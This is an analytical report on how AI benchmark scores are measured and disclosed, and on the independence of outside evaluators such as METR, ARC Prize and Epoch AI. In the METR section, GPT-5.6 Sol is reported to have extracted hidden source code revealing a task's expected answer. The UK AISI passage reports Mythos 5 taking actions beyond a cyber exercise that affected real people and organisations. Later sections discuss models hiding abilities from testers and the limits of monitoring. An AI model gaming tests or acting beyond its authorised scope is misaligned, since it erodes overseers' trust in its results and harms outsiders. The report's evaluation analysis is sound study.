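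The tests can be unstable. ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program and asks it to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original programs scored below 90% on their hidden tests. A language model grader can also give the same work different marks, so on DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic has the grader mark each report five times and uses the average.

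### What developers disclose

Anthropic's standard is to run each task five times, which for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 meant 445 attempts at 89 tasks. It uses a different number fairly often. In June it made ten attempts per problem on a six-problem mathematics olympiad and four per problem on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems. Each point on its chart of effort levels for Humanity's Last Exam came from a single run, though that test has 2,500 questions.

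Google published a separate methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs for SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified, and an unspecified number ("multiple trials") for smaller benchmarks. Google DeepMind's page for its newer Gemini 4 models lists scores without run counts or margins of error. OpenAI's page for Astra also has neither.

Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists a score of 58.7% for GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.4 points. That leaderboard requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to test coding agents. The separate leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, uses three trials per task, according to Terminal-Bench's release announcement.

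| Source | Model and benchmark | Runs or trials per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Fable 5, SWE-bench Verified and Pro | 5 | None |
| Anthropic, September | Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 15 | ±1.6 to 2 points |
| Anthropic, September | Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench-Science | 10 | ±3.5 to 4.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 3 | None in the announcement |
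| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra, all benchmarks | Not stated | None |
| Google, May | Gemini 3.5 Flash, SWE-bench Pro | 5 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, all benchmarks | Not stated | None |
| Terminal-Bench | Z.ai's GLM 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | At least 5 | ±2.4 points |

When a developer doesn't state the number of runs, readers can sometimes work out a minimum from the score's decimal places. OpenAI's internal edition of ExploitBench has 20 security flaws, so a single pass-or-fail run can only produce a multiple of 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which matches 11 successes in 200 attempts. If each attempt either passed or failed, OpenAI must have made at least ten attempts at each flaw.

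Google DeepMind's table, by contrast, suggests that its RiemannBench scores come from single runs. It lists 72.0% for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Astra, and 76.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. If the benchmark still has 25 problems, those scores are exactly 18 and 19 correct answers, as a single run would produce. With 25 problems, Claude Opus 5.5's 69.6% must be an average, for example 87 correct answers over five runs. An average can also equal a whole number of correct answers by chance. If Google's scores do come from single runs, Argon solved one more problem than Carbon.

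### Calculating the standard error

Much of the current advice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set of similar tasks. A score can then be wrong because the sample was unusually easy or hard for the model, or because the model was lucky or unlucky on those tasks.

Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular task in one attempt. The result is either 1 or 0, and its variance (a measure of spread) is p(1 − p). That is zero for a task the model always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for a task it solves half the time. Averaging K independent attempts divides this variance by K. The value of p also differs from task to task, which adds a variance that repetition can't reduce. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides the total by N:

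variance of the score = (variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p) ÷ K) ÷ N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. Its average score is 50%. The variance of p is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, because p is 0.5 away from the average on 80% of the tasks. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

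With one run, the variance of the score is (0.20 + 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.05, or 5.0 percentage points. With five runs it is 4.6 points. If the question is only about these 100 tasks, the variance of p drops out of the formula and the standard error is much smaller:

| Runs | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
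| 5 | 4.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. After five runs, the interval is about 48% to 52% for the model's average on these 100 tasks, but about 41% to 59% for its average on tasks of this kind in general.

### Which error does a claim need?

The smaller error is right for a claim about the benchmark itself, such as that another laboratory should get nearly the same score on the same tasks. A claim that a model is good at programming needs the larger error, because the claim extends to tasks outside the benchmark. Most benchmarks are supposed to represent a wider field, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the exception of a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner only needs to know those questions.

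Developers often don't specify which kind of error they are reporting. Anthropic's standard error for Terminal-Bench-Science is about twice its standard error for Terminal-Bench 4.0, despite similar numbers of trials. Anthropic explains that on two-thirds of the science tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

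That explanation fits the Terminal-Bench-Science figure, but the two standard errors probably come from different calculations. Treating Fable 5.1's 990 trials on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and treating Mythos 5.1's 660 trials the same way gives 1.9. Both match Anthropic's stated range of 1.6 to 2 points. But the trials covered only 66 tasks, so they are not independent, and Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. If the model's success rates on the tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the standard error for tasks of this kind would be about 3.8 points. Terminal-Bench-Science is therefore not necessarily the noisier benchmark.

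The margins on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard may have a similar limitation. Wang cites the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench as an example of research that measures variation between runs but ignores the choice of tasks. GLM 5.1's margin of 2.4 points is probably too small for a claim about command-line work in general.

Related tasks also increase a score's uncertainty. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this for an Anthropic model, the standard error on DROP was three times what the simple calculation gave. Coding benchmarks have the same problem. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well has an advantage on every task from it.

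Even the larger standard error is calculated as if the benchmark's makers had chosen tasks at random from the kind of work a reader cares about, which they rarely do. FrontierCode's Main set, for example, consists of the 100 hardest of 150 tasks. The standard error doesn't reflect how much those tasks differ from a customer's ordinary work.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A launch table mainly compares models, and comparisons can be much more precise than individual scores. If both models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. The tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task, then calculates the standard error of those differences:

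variance of the difference = (variance of p₁ − p₂ across tasks + average of p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ K + average of p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ K) ÷ N

Suppose a second model matches the one in the earlier example on 80 tasks, always solving the same 40 and always failing the other 40, but solves the remaining 20 tasks 75% of the time. It averages 55%, a lead of five points. After five runs of each model, an unpaired comparison has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the lead looks like it could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison has a standard error of only 1.7 points, about a third of the lead.

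Repeated runs are far more valuable here than they were for a single score. With one run each, the paired standard error would be 3.1 points, and the five-point lead would fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance. (A difference is significant by that standard if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.)

Wang found the same pattern after comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Once a tester pairs the results, luck within runs usually contributes more noise than the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging many runs lowers the required gap to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

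Launch tables contain only averages, so readers can't make paired comparisons, which require both models' results on each task. Miller recommended in 2024 that developers publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. He also recommended printing the standard error under each score. Anthropic's summary table for Fable 5.1 still has no standard errors, although the text gives them for some benchmarks.

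Some gaps are large enough to be significant without these methods. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic measured 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5. If each score has a standard error of 4.5 points, this 23.6-point gap is more than three and a half times its own standard error, even in an unpaired comparison. Smaller gaps need more care, especially when a leaderboard has many of them. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for these calculations and applies it to a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

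### How much do coding agents vary?

In the largest experiment on this question, Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested three open models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, the typical distance between one run and the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

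Setting the temperature to 0 made attempts diverge later but didn't reduce the variation in scores, and it could also change the average score. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because a model that must give its most likely answer may always solve a task it previously solved 60% of the time, and never solve one it previously solved 40% of the time. This increases the differences between tasks, which more runs can't remove.

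Bjarnason and colleagues used the median standard deviation of 1.5 points to calculate how many runs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. By that standard, the five runs that Anthropic and Google use for SWE-bench are too few to detect differences of a point or two. The calculation covers only improvement on those 500 tasks, which may not extend to other tasks.

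The KTH models were much weaker than those launched in 2026, whose scores may vary more or less. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and update 32 web applications, reports three runs for several recent models, scored from 0 to 1. Fable 5's standard deviation was 0.004. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had standard deviations of about 0.025 and were only 0.001 apart in the main results, which is too small a difference to rank them. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so Fable 5 may be less steady than it looks.

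*AgentSWE* (2026) found far more variation when it measured the same unmodified agent four or five times on each of several benchmarks. The standard deviation was 14.5 points on a Terminal-Bench test, 10.4 on the web research test BrowseComp and 7.8 on OSWorld. Chance can't easily explain figures that large if each run used the full benchmark. With 89 independent pass-or-fail tasks, for instance, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 5.3 points. Probably either the runs used only a few tasks or some problems affected whole runs.

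Outside researchers have also repeated tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of the model in Claude Code on planning and scheduling problems, with standard deviations of up to 6.5 points. For one of the three, the researchers used the complete run closest to the results in the main table, which could make the model look more consistent than it is.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) covers only one task, with 52 identical runs of each combination and a continuous measure of the finished work. That measure can reveal differences in quality that a pass-or-fail test misses, but results from one task can't show how much the average over a whole benchmark varies.

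### Several attempts at one task

Variation between runs can help when a user is able to try again. Four measures treat repeated attempts differently. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The all-k rate, written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. In majority voting, the model answers several times and submits its most common answer.

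A tester can estimate pass@k and the all-k rate from a larger number of attempts. If a model solves a task c times in m attempts, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

all-k rate = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

For example, a model that solves a task in two of five attempts has an estimated pass@3 of 90%, because nine of the ten possible groups of three attempts contain at least one success. Its all-three rate is zero, since no group contains three successes. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

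| Model | Pass@1 | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model with 100 tasks | 50.0% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The results for the two real models come from Bjarnason and colleagues, and each model's results are for a single harness. A wide gap between the last two columns means that a model solves many tasks only some of the time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found such gaps in a test of coding work beyond fixing reported issues. The share of tasks solved at least once in three tries (pass@3) was two to three times the share solved in all three.

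A benchmark score can depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. Sol's rates were 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. The much smaller rise suggests that Sol kept failing the same tasks, and more attempts would probably not have helped much.

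Pass@k is useful if the user can easily recognise a success. A security researcher knows at once whether an attack on a test machine has worked, but a programmer who has to review four long code changes to find the good one benefits much less from a high pass@4. The all-k rate is more relevant to a company that plans to run an agent many times without supervision.

Majority voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but the answers have to be comparable. It suits mathematics problems with a single numerical answer better than software projects, where two correct solutions may share hardly any code. Voting can also make results worse. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority of three answers raises a 60% success rate to 65% but lowers a 40% rate to 35%.

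Measures other than pass@1 usually require more computing per task, so their scores aren't comparable with single-attempt scores. Google specifies in its methods note that its Gemini scores are pass@1 unless otherwise stated, and that tests labelled "single attempt" don't use majority voting.

### The highest score at any effort level

Another problem is that OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, which tends to overstate performance. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of five effort levels, and each test is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error and a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest of the five measured scores would be 1.16 standard errors above the true score, so the reported score would be about 2.3 points too high.

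The average excess would also grow with the number of levels, from 1.1 points with two equal levels to 3.1 with ten. So a model with more settings, or a developer that tries more of them, gets a slightly larger advantage.

Only luck within runs causes this bias, because an easy set of tasks raises the scores at every level together. More runs at each level therefore reduce it. In the example with 100 tasks, choosing the best of five equal levels adds about 2.6 points to the score with one run at each level and 1.2 points with five runs at each level.

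The bias is smaller when one level is much better than the others, because that level will nearly always have the highest measured score and the developer has good reason to choose it. The bias is largest when the levels are nearly equal, as with Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results in the Provider Adapter harness. Those six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and OpenAI's table gives the highest. The 1.3-point difference between the high and max levels may be partly luck.

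Anthropic avoids most of this bias by using max effort as its standard. The exception is FrontierCode, where it uses each model's best effort level, as Cognition does. This benefits all the models, though not necessarily equally.

Developers could remove the bias by using one set of runs to choose the effort level and a new set to measure the score. They could also publish the results at every level, as Anthropic does in charts for several benchmarks. Readers could then see whether the best score is part of a clear trend or stands out from similar scores at the effort levels just above and below it.

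### The cost of more runs

Testing strong models repeatedly is expensive. A Terminal-Bench 3.0 chart plots the cost of testing each model on a scale that runs to $10,000. One run of Fable 5.2 at max effort on FrontierCode 2.0 costs about $5,900, so five cost about $29,500.

Precise comparisons cost much more. If results on FrontierCode 2.0 varied as much per task as those in the KTH experiment, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 34 runs of each model, because FrontierCode 2.0 has only about a quarter as many tasks. That would cost around $200,000 for Fable 5.2 at max effort, or $30,000 at high effort. A large developer could pay this for a few important benchmarks, but most university researchers could not.

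To measure general ability, it is better to spend extra attempts on new tasks than on repeated runs. In the example with 100 tasks, running each task five times reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.6 points, while running 500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.2. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 and FrontierCode 2.0 has 132.

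However, good tasks are harder to get than extra attempts. The maintainers who wrote the original FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each task, while another attempt by Fable 5.2 costs $44.70 even at max effort. Owners of small benchmarks therefore have good reason to repeat their tasks, especially for paired comparisons.

Some researchers have repeated their runs on a large scale. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes five runs of 21 models on three coding benchmarks, a total of 138,600 attempts. It counts failures caused by the computing system along with all others, because leaving them out can inflate a score.

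Teams with less money can choose more carefully which benchmark tasks to run. *DeltaSelect* uses past results to select part of a benchmark, on which a team compares the current version of its agent with a modified one. The result is meaningful only for that comparison, so it is enough for a programmer deciding whether to keep a change to a harness but can't replace a full benchmark score in a launch table.

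The cost of testing may explain why a developer runs a benchmark only once, but not why it doesn't report the number of runs. OpenAI and Google could add run counts to their launch tables at almost no cost, along with standard errors wherever they already have results from repeated runs.

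## What do outside evaluators do before a model is released?

Developers run most of the tests behind a launch table themselves. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reports that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, while METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested the model's ability to do AI research. Outsiders take part in launches in four roles:

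| Role | Examples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark owner | ARC Prize, Epoch AI, Cognition | Runs its own benchmark on the model, or lets the developer run it |
| Index publisher | Artificial Analysis, Vals AI | Runs many benchmarks by one method and ranks the models |
| Customer | Jane Street, Harvey, Higgsfield AI | Tries the model on its own work and supplies a quotation |
| Safety evaluator | METR, UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour |

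Benchmark owners and index publishers produce scores that a developer can include in its launch table. Five of the 40 rows in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra are tests that ARC Prize or Artificial Analysis runs. Safety evaluators such as METR don't normally check that table, so their involvement in a launch doesn't confirm a model's coding scores.

Customers supply the weakest evidence. Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes legal software, told OpenAI that Astra identifies unsupported assumptions and turns gaps into drafting positions. That is more specific than most praise, but readers can't tell how many documents Harvey tried or who judged the results. OpenAI's startup fund also invested in Harvey in 2022, which OpenAI doesn't mention beside the quotation.

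Some of the quotations also come from evaluators' employees. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes the story as "end of one era, start of another", which readers cannot check.

### How ARC Prize tests an unreleased model

ARC Prize is the easiest benchmark owner to examine because it publishes its testing policy. The foundation writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, then runs its own open-source software against the developer's API. This sends the hidden tasks to the developer's computers, so ARC Prize requires every developer to agree not to keep them. It also turns off web search so that a model can't leak the tasks to other sites.

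ARC Prize calls this set "Semi-Private" because some tasks may still leak over time. It watches for unexpected changes in the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also keeps a more restricted set for its own competition.

The ARC Prize Foundation takes donations and free computing credits from AI companies, including those whose models it tests. In *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation welcomed five AI laboratories as sponsors and promised to spend their money on ARC-AGI-3, for example on more games. Its policy is to disclose all donors and give them no influence over testing. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a laboratory, such as shares or a pending job, must stay out of decisions about that laboratory's results.

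An academic panel provides some outside supervision of ARC Prize Foundation's verification process, but less than the original announcement suggested. The foundation said that the panel would audit the process, but under the current policy the panel gives the foundation's approach a "high-level review" and does not check every result.

The rules on publication are stricter. ARC Prize publishes the score of a model it tested early within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't impose a longer delay. A developer that leaves a poor score out of its launch table therefore can't suppress it for long, though the score can still come out too late for the launch coverage. The deadline doesn't apply if the developer decides not to release the model.

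ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the Semi-Private set to $10,000, but at least two of its Astra runs cost far more, one of them over $26,000. The policy links to the Astra results but includes no exception for them. Making an exception may have been sensible, since a strict limit could have left the test unfinished, but other developers would want to know whether they can get one too.

### Is it the same model?

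A pre-release score is useful to customers only if they receive the model the evaluator tested. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The version that Meta released for download was different and later ranked much lower.

That leaderboard, Arena, now marks the score of an unreleased model as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. It also removes any model whose API doesn't stay available for at least 30 days after launch. ARC Prize's policy has no comparable label, although its 30-day deadline leaves time for a second test.

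METR has also tested early versions. On 9 November, METR (2026) published its evaluation of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in a later report. The evaluation used observations from 23 September, so its conclusions were almost seven weeks old when published, and METR directed readers to a newer assessment based on far more internal information.

### A report on launch day

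Artificial Analysis published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI's table already included Artificial Analysis's scores, so the firm almost certainly had early access. The report doesn't mention that access, its terms or who paid for the tokens. METR opens most of its reports on unreleased models with a note on independence, and Artificial Analysis could do the same in two or three sentences.

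The report is still useful because it covers results OpenAI left out. OpenAI's page has a section headed "A step change in professional work", but its table has no row for GDPval, OpenAI's own set of tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis ran an adapted version of GDPval and found Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point deficit means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 39% of the time.

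Artificial Analysis also found drops of two to three points on tests of customer support, scientific programming and long documents. On its long office projects, Astra improved overall but scored lower on presentation quality, where Sol still led every model. OpenAI had called Astra its best model for producing well-laid-out slides. The two tests may have used different criteria, but a customer who makes many slides would want to know about both.

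Some of the firm's findings favoured OpenAI. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The mix of good and bad results is some evidence that OpenAI did not control the report, though a company could also accept a few bad results in return for publicity on launch day.

### What a safety evaluator receives

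Developers can give outside evaluators extensive access and support. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's June evaluation, along with a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

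| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion is probably right, but it isn't fully independent of OpenAI's own testing.

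METR's evaluations of Anthropic's models have relied even more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks, along with what METR already knew about earlier models. It supplemented this with its own tests. Anthropic gave METR API access, with visible reasoning, for ten business days.

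METR had the same ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. In one, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model under set constraints. METR (2026) says this work was not meant to verify that Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds, and did not assess whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend.

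Short tests can also lack tasks hard enough to show a model's limits. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set the limit. METR still judged, partly from a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

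Safety evaluators often need a version of the model that customers can't get. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so a test with the safeguards on could miss that ability. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general release models turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but left the model connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

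### Who may publish what?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

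Under Anthropic's terms for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, by contrast, METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR could therefore refuse to approve a misleading summary. But readers see only the final text, so they can't tell what Anthropic changed.

Both arrangements could make an evaluator more cautious even if the developer never blocks a sentence. An evaluator that depends on a company for early access has a reason to avoid arguing over wording. These reports show no sign that METR softened its conclusions, but an outsider would find that hard to detect.

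### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR also reviews the documents in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment through eight claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which was enough to judge whether the reasoning was coherent and supported by the evidence. They could also compare it with the public version, and examples missing from the latter led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would believe.

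But they could not confirm from the report alone that its facts were correct or that Anthropic had left out nothing important. They would have needed other material, such as records of the models' behaviour inside the company, or tests of their own.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

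In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had supported the argument with a survey of its employees and shared additional private material with METR. METR found that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the survey's small sample and wording. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

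In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", which was much deeper than METR's earlier access. METR published the first results in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

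METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers advance faster. METR was allowed to share its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR's judgment because they can't see the evidence.

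### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known argument about a benchmark owner's independence concerned Epoch AI. When it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, existing models scored under 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI first revealed OpenAI's funding for the work after that announcement, in a revised version of its paper on the benchmark.

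In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its competitors did not.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set of problems reserved for independent checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

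Epoch AI later published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to about 50. When Epoch AI added the harder Tier 4, again with OpenAI's funding, it withheld 20 problems from OpenAI. These changes made it possible to compare a model's results on problems that OpenAI had and had not seen. In Epoch AI's own test in April 2025, the released o3 scored about 10%. The difference from the December score isn't evidence of cheating, because the model, the settings and the set of problems had all changed.

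Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and its promise not to may well have been sincere. But a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by measuring progress on the real problems while building a model and choosing the methods that work best on them. A verbal promise not to train on the problems does not prevent this, and outsiders would have difficulty verifying that promise.

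The dispute still affects how readers should interpret Astra's 98% on Tier 4. If OpenAI still has access to most of the problems, that could explain some of Astra's lead of nearly ten points over Fable 5.1. It is unlikely to explain most of the score, because Anthropic neither commissioned nor owns the benchmark, and OpenAI's table shows its models Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scoring 87.8% and 73.2%.

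### Cognition's several roles

Epoch AI had a financial relationship with one developer, while Cognition has commercial relationships with several. Cognition buys access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for Devin and competes with both companies through SWE-2. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but it would also benefit if their models looked worse than its own.

Silas Alberti of Cognition says on the Astra page that Astra achieved "state-of-the-art performance on our internal testing benchmark". That benchmark measures how well Devin tests software and is separate from FrontierCode. A reader who knows Cognition mainly as a benchmark owner could easily mistake this customer's private result for an official score.

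The conflict of interest is most serious when Cognition tests SWE-2, because its employees can see the hidden tasks and have a stake in the result. ARC Prize bars anyone with shares in a developer from decisions about testing that developer's models. Under the same rule, Cognition would probably have to exclude many of the people who built FrontierCode.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that Cognition has abused its position. The company itself published SWE-2's drop in the FrontierCode 2.0 ranking, though it could have left the model out. Even so, an outside organisation should run the test when Cognition launches its next model, because one unflattering result doesn't guarantee that later ones will be fair.

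### Is METR independent enough?

METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Its funding comes from other sources, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. In this respect, METR has a stronger claim to independence than an accounting firm, which charges the company it audits.

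METR can test any model after its release, but it needs the developer's permission to test one beforehand or to see the developer's private records. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen and were done without the companies' involvement.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

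The social ties are a legitimate concern, but METR's record suggests they haven't silenced it. METR found a counting error in one of Anthropic's reports and called the evidence in another inadequate, even though Anthropic had a veto over the second review. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish criticism within the agreed limits but can't stop a launch or make Anthropic keep giving it access.

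### Proposed standards

Most proposals for outside evaluation concern safety and go beyond a brief test of a finished model. METR argues that traditional pre-release testing can't show whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. It therefore recommends that evaluators examine records of incidents inside the company and consider whether training may have concealed worse problems. It also recommends that they assess whether the company's own AI agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much those agents are speeding up research.

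Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They also need to be independent, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

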